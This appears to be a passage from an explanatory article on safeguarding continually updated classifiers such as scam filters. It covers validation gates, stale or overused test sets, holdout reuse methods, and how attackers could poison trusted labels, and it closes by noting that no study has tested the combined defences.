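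Late feedback adds to the delay. *DT-GOL* (2026), a paper on online learning with late labels, notes that detectors relying on those labels can miss a change while waiting for them.

Caution about updating does the most harm when the current model has already failed. In one of Fernández-Barrios and colleagues' replays of recorded traffic, a classifier trained on Wednesday's traffic had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on harmless traffic) of 52% on Friday's, little better than guessing. Replacing the model after every alarm raised this by 35 percentage points. A gate that used 32 labels per decision kept 28 points of that gain, but a gate with a formal limit on false approvals kept only 1.

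Replacing the model after every alarm did at least as well as never updating it in all 13 replays. The gates were more useful in simulations where nothing had changed and the new model had only a quarter as much training data as the old one. In those simulations, automatic replacement lowered performance by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the strictest simple gate recovered most of the loss. When both models had the same amount of data, there was almost no loss to recover.

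### An outdated trusted set

The trusted set contains about 500 old delivery notices, 475 of them genuine, until the company replaces them. A filter that has correctly learned to block the new scams would misclassify 450 more of these notices, which lowers its score by 4.5 points. The gate would reject the correct update once it changed the answers on about 45 of them.

Adding the reviewers' 50 fresh labels would not solve this, because the adapted filter would gain about 40 correct answers on the new notices and still lose 450 on the old ones. The company has to remove the old notices or give them much less weight.

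Alarm thresholds can also go out of date. Soriano and colleagues warned that an update rule tuned on old validation data may become too cautious or too reactive. In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) tested a forecasting model for computer workloads that updates when its recent errors exceed their average on validation data. On one simulated change, it updated 42 times in 301 steps. With a fixed threshold close to the measured one, it updated only 23 times and its error was 3% higher.

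### A worn-out test set

Even a correct test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each decision reveals something about the examples in it. Suppose somebody submits 1,000 models that guess at random between two answers, and learns only whether each scored above or below 50% on the same 10,000 examples. If they reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote will score about 60% on those examples but still only 50% on new ones.

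A test set loses reliability more slowly when it is used to check ordinary updates, because nobody designs them to exploit it. But an attacker who can tell which updates went live gets the same kind of information as the person in this example.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing test data more safely. The algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the developer receives the test score with random noise added.

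The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. The guarantee also assumes that all examples come from one unchanging distribution, so it does not apply when the data drifts.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, noted that earlier methods with such guarantees need extremely large datasets. They designed tests that work with smaller datasets. In these tests, the developer learns only whether each update passed.

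Even these yes-or-no answers can influence later updates. Ten tests in a row could involve 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different models, depending on which updates passed. If the developer divides a 5% allowance for false approvals equally among them, an update must beat the old model by 3.9 standard errors in the test instead of 1.6. For the phone company, this raises the required gain from 0.33 to 0.78 points. Feng and colleagues relaxed this requirement by passing an approved update's share of the allowance on to later tests and by accounting for how similar successive models are.

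Using a new test set for every update avoids the problem but needs many more labels. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number needed to measure every model's accuracy to within a chosen margin. For 50 models, a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, it requires about 38,000 examples per model, or 1.9 million in total.

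Developers can also wait to replace a test set until they have used it too many times. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a tool that raises an alarm at that point. Developers can then switch to a new test set and use the old examples for training.

The phone company could replace the oldest 1,000 messages each month, which would also help keep the labels current. Each message would still take part in about 300 daily decisions before the company replaced it.

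### A poisoned trusted set

Trusted labels are only as safe as the people who supply them. If the company took its trusted labels from ordinary users to save money, an attacker could submit false reports and also corrupt the test of the resulting update. The trusted set has only ten messages from the small courier, so six false labels, 0.06% of the set, would make a poisoned filter look better on those messages than an unpoisoned one.

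Random errors in the trusted labels do much less harm. In an early experiment by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, the gate still avoided harmful updates when up to 40% of its labels were wrong at random. This is because, with two classes, reversing a share f of the labels at random multiplies the measured difference between two models by 1 − 2f on average. At f = 40%, a loss of 1 point still looks like a loss, but of only 0.2 points, and the gate would need 25 times as many labels to measure it equally well. An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse, however, can make a loss look like a gain.

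Paid reviewers do not completely solve the problem, because an attacker may be able to choose what they review. Suppose the attacker sends thousands of real scams that imitate the small courier's notices. The reviewers correctly label them as scams, the fresh sample appears to confirm a change, and the filter then learns to block the courier's genuine messages too. The spam in the SpamBayes attacks also had correct labels. The company could guard against this by getting genuine messages directly from the courier and including them in a separate test.

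### Whether anyone has tested the combination

No published study appears to have tested a validation gate and a change-aware step size together against an attacker who adapts to both. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues came close to testing the gate and alarm together, but they replaced whole models instead of changing a step size. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data, the alarms or the test labels. Miao and colleagues used validation data to decide when to update, but did not test each update before keeping it. Their comparison of detectors used simulated drift and no attacker.

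Research on malware detection has a similar gap. *ADAPT* (2025), which retrains malware detectors partly on labels the detectors produce, describes defence against targeted poisoning as an open challenge.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot show how the combination would perform, because one safeguard can weaken another. In Han and Qu's forecasting system, for example, an alarm switched off the check for extreme errors. A useful experiment would let the attacker see which updates go live and divide a fixed number of accounts among planting reports, setting off alarms and influencing the trusted sample. It would also include real changes that the model should learn, since a loop that rejected every update would otherwise look safe.
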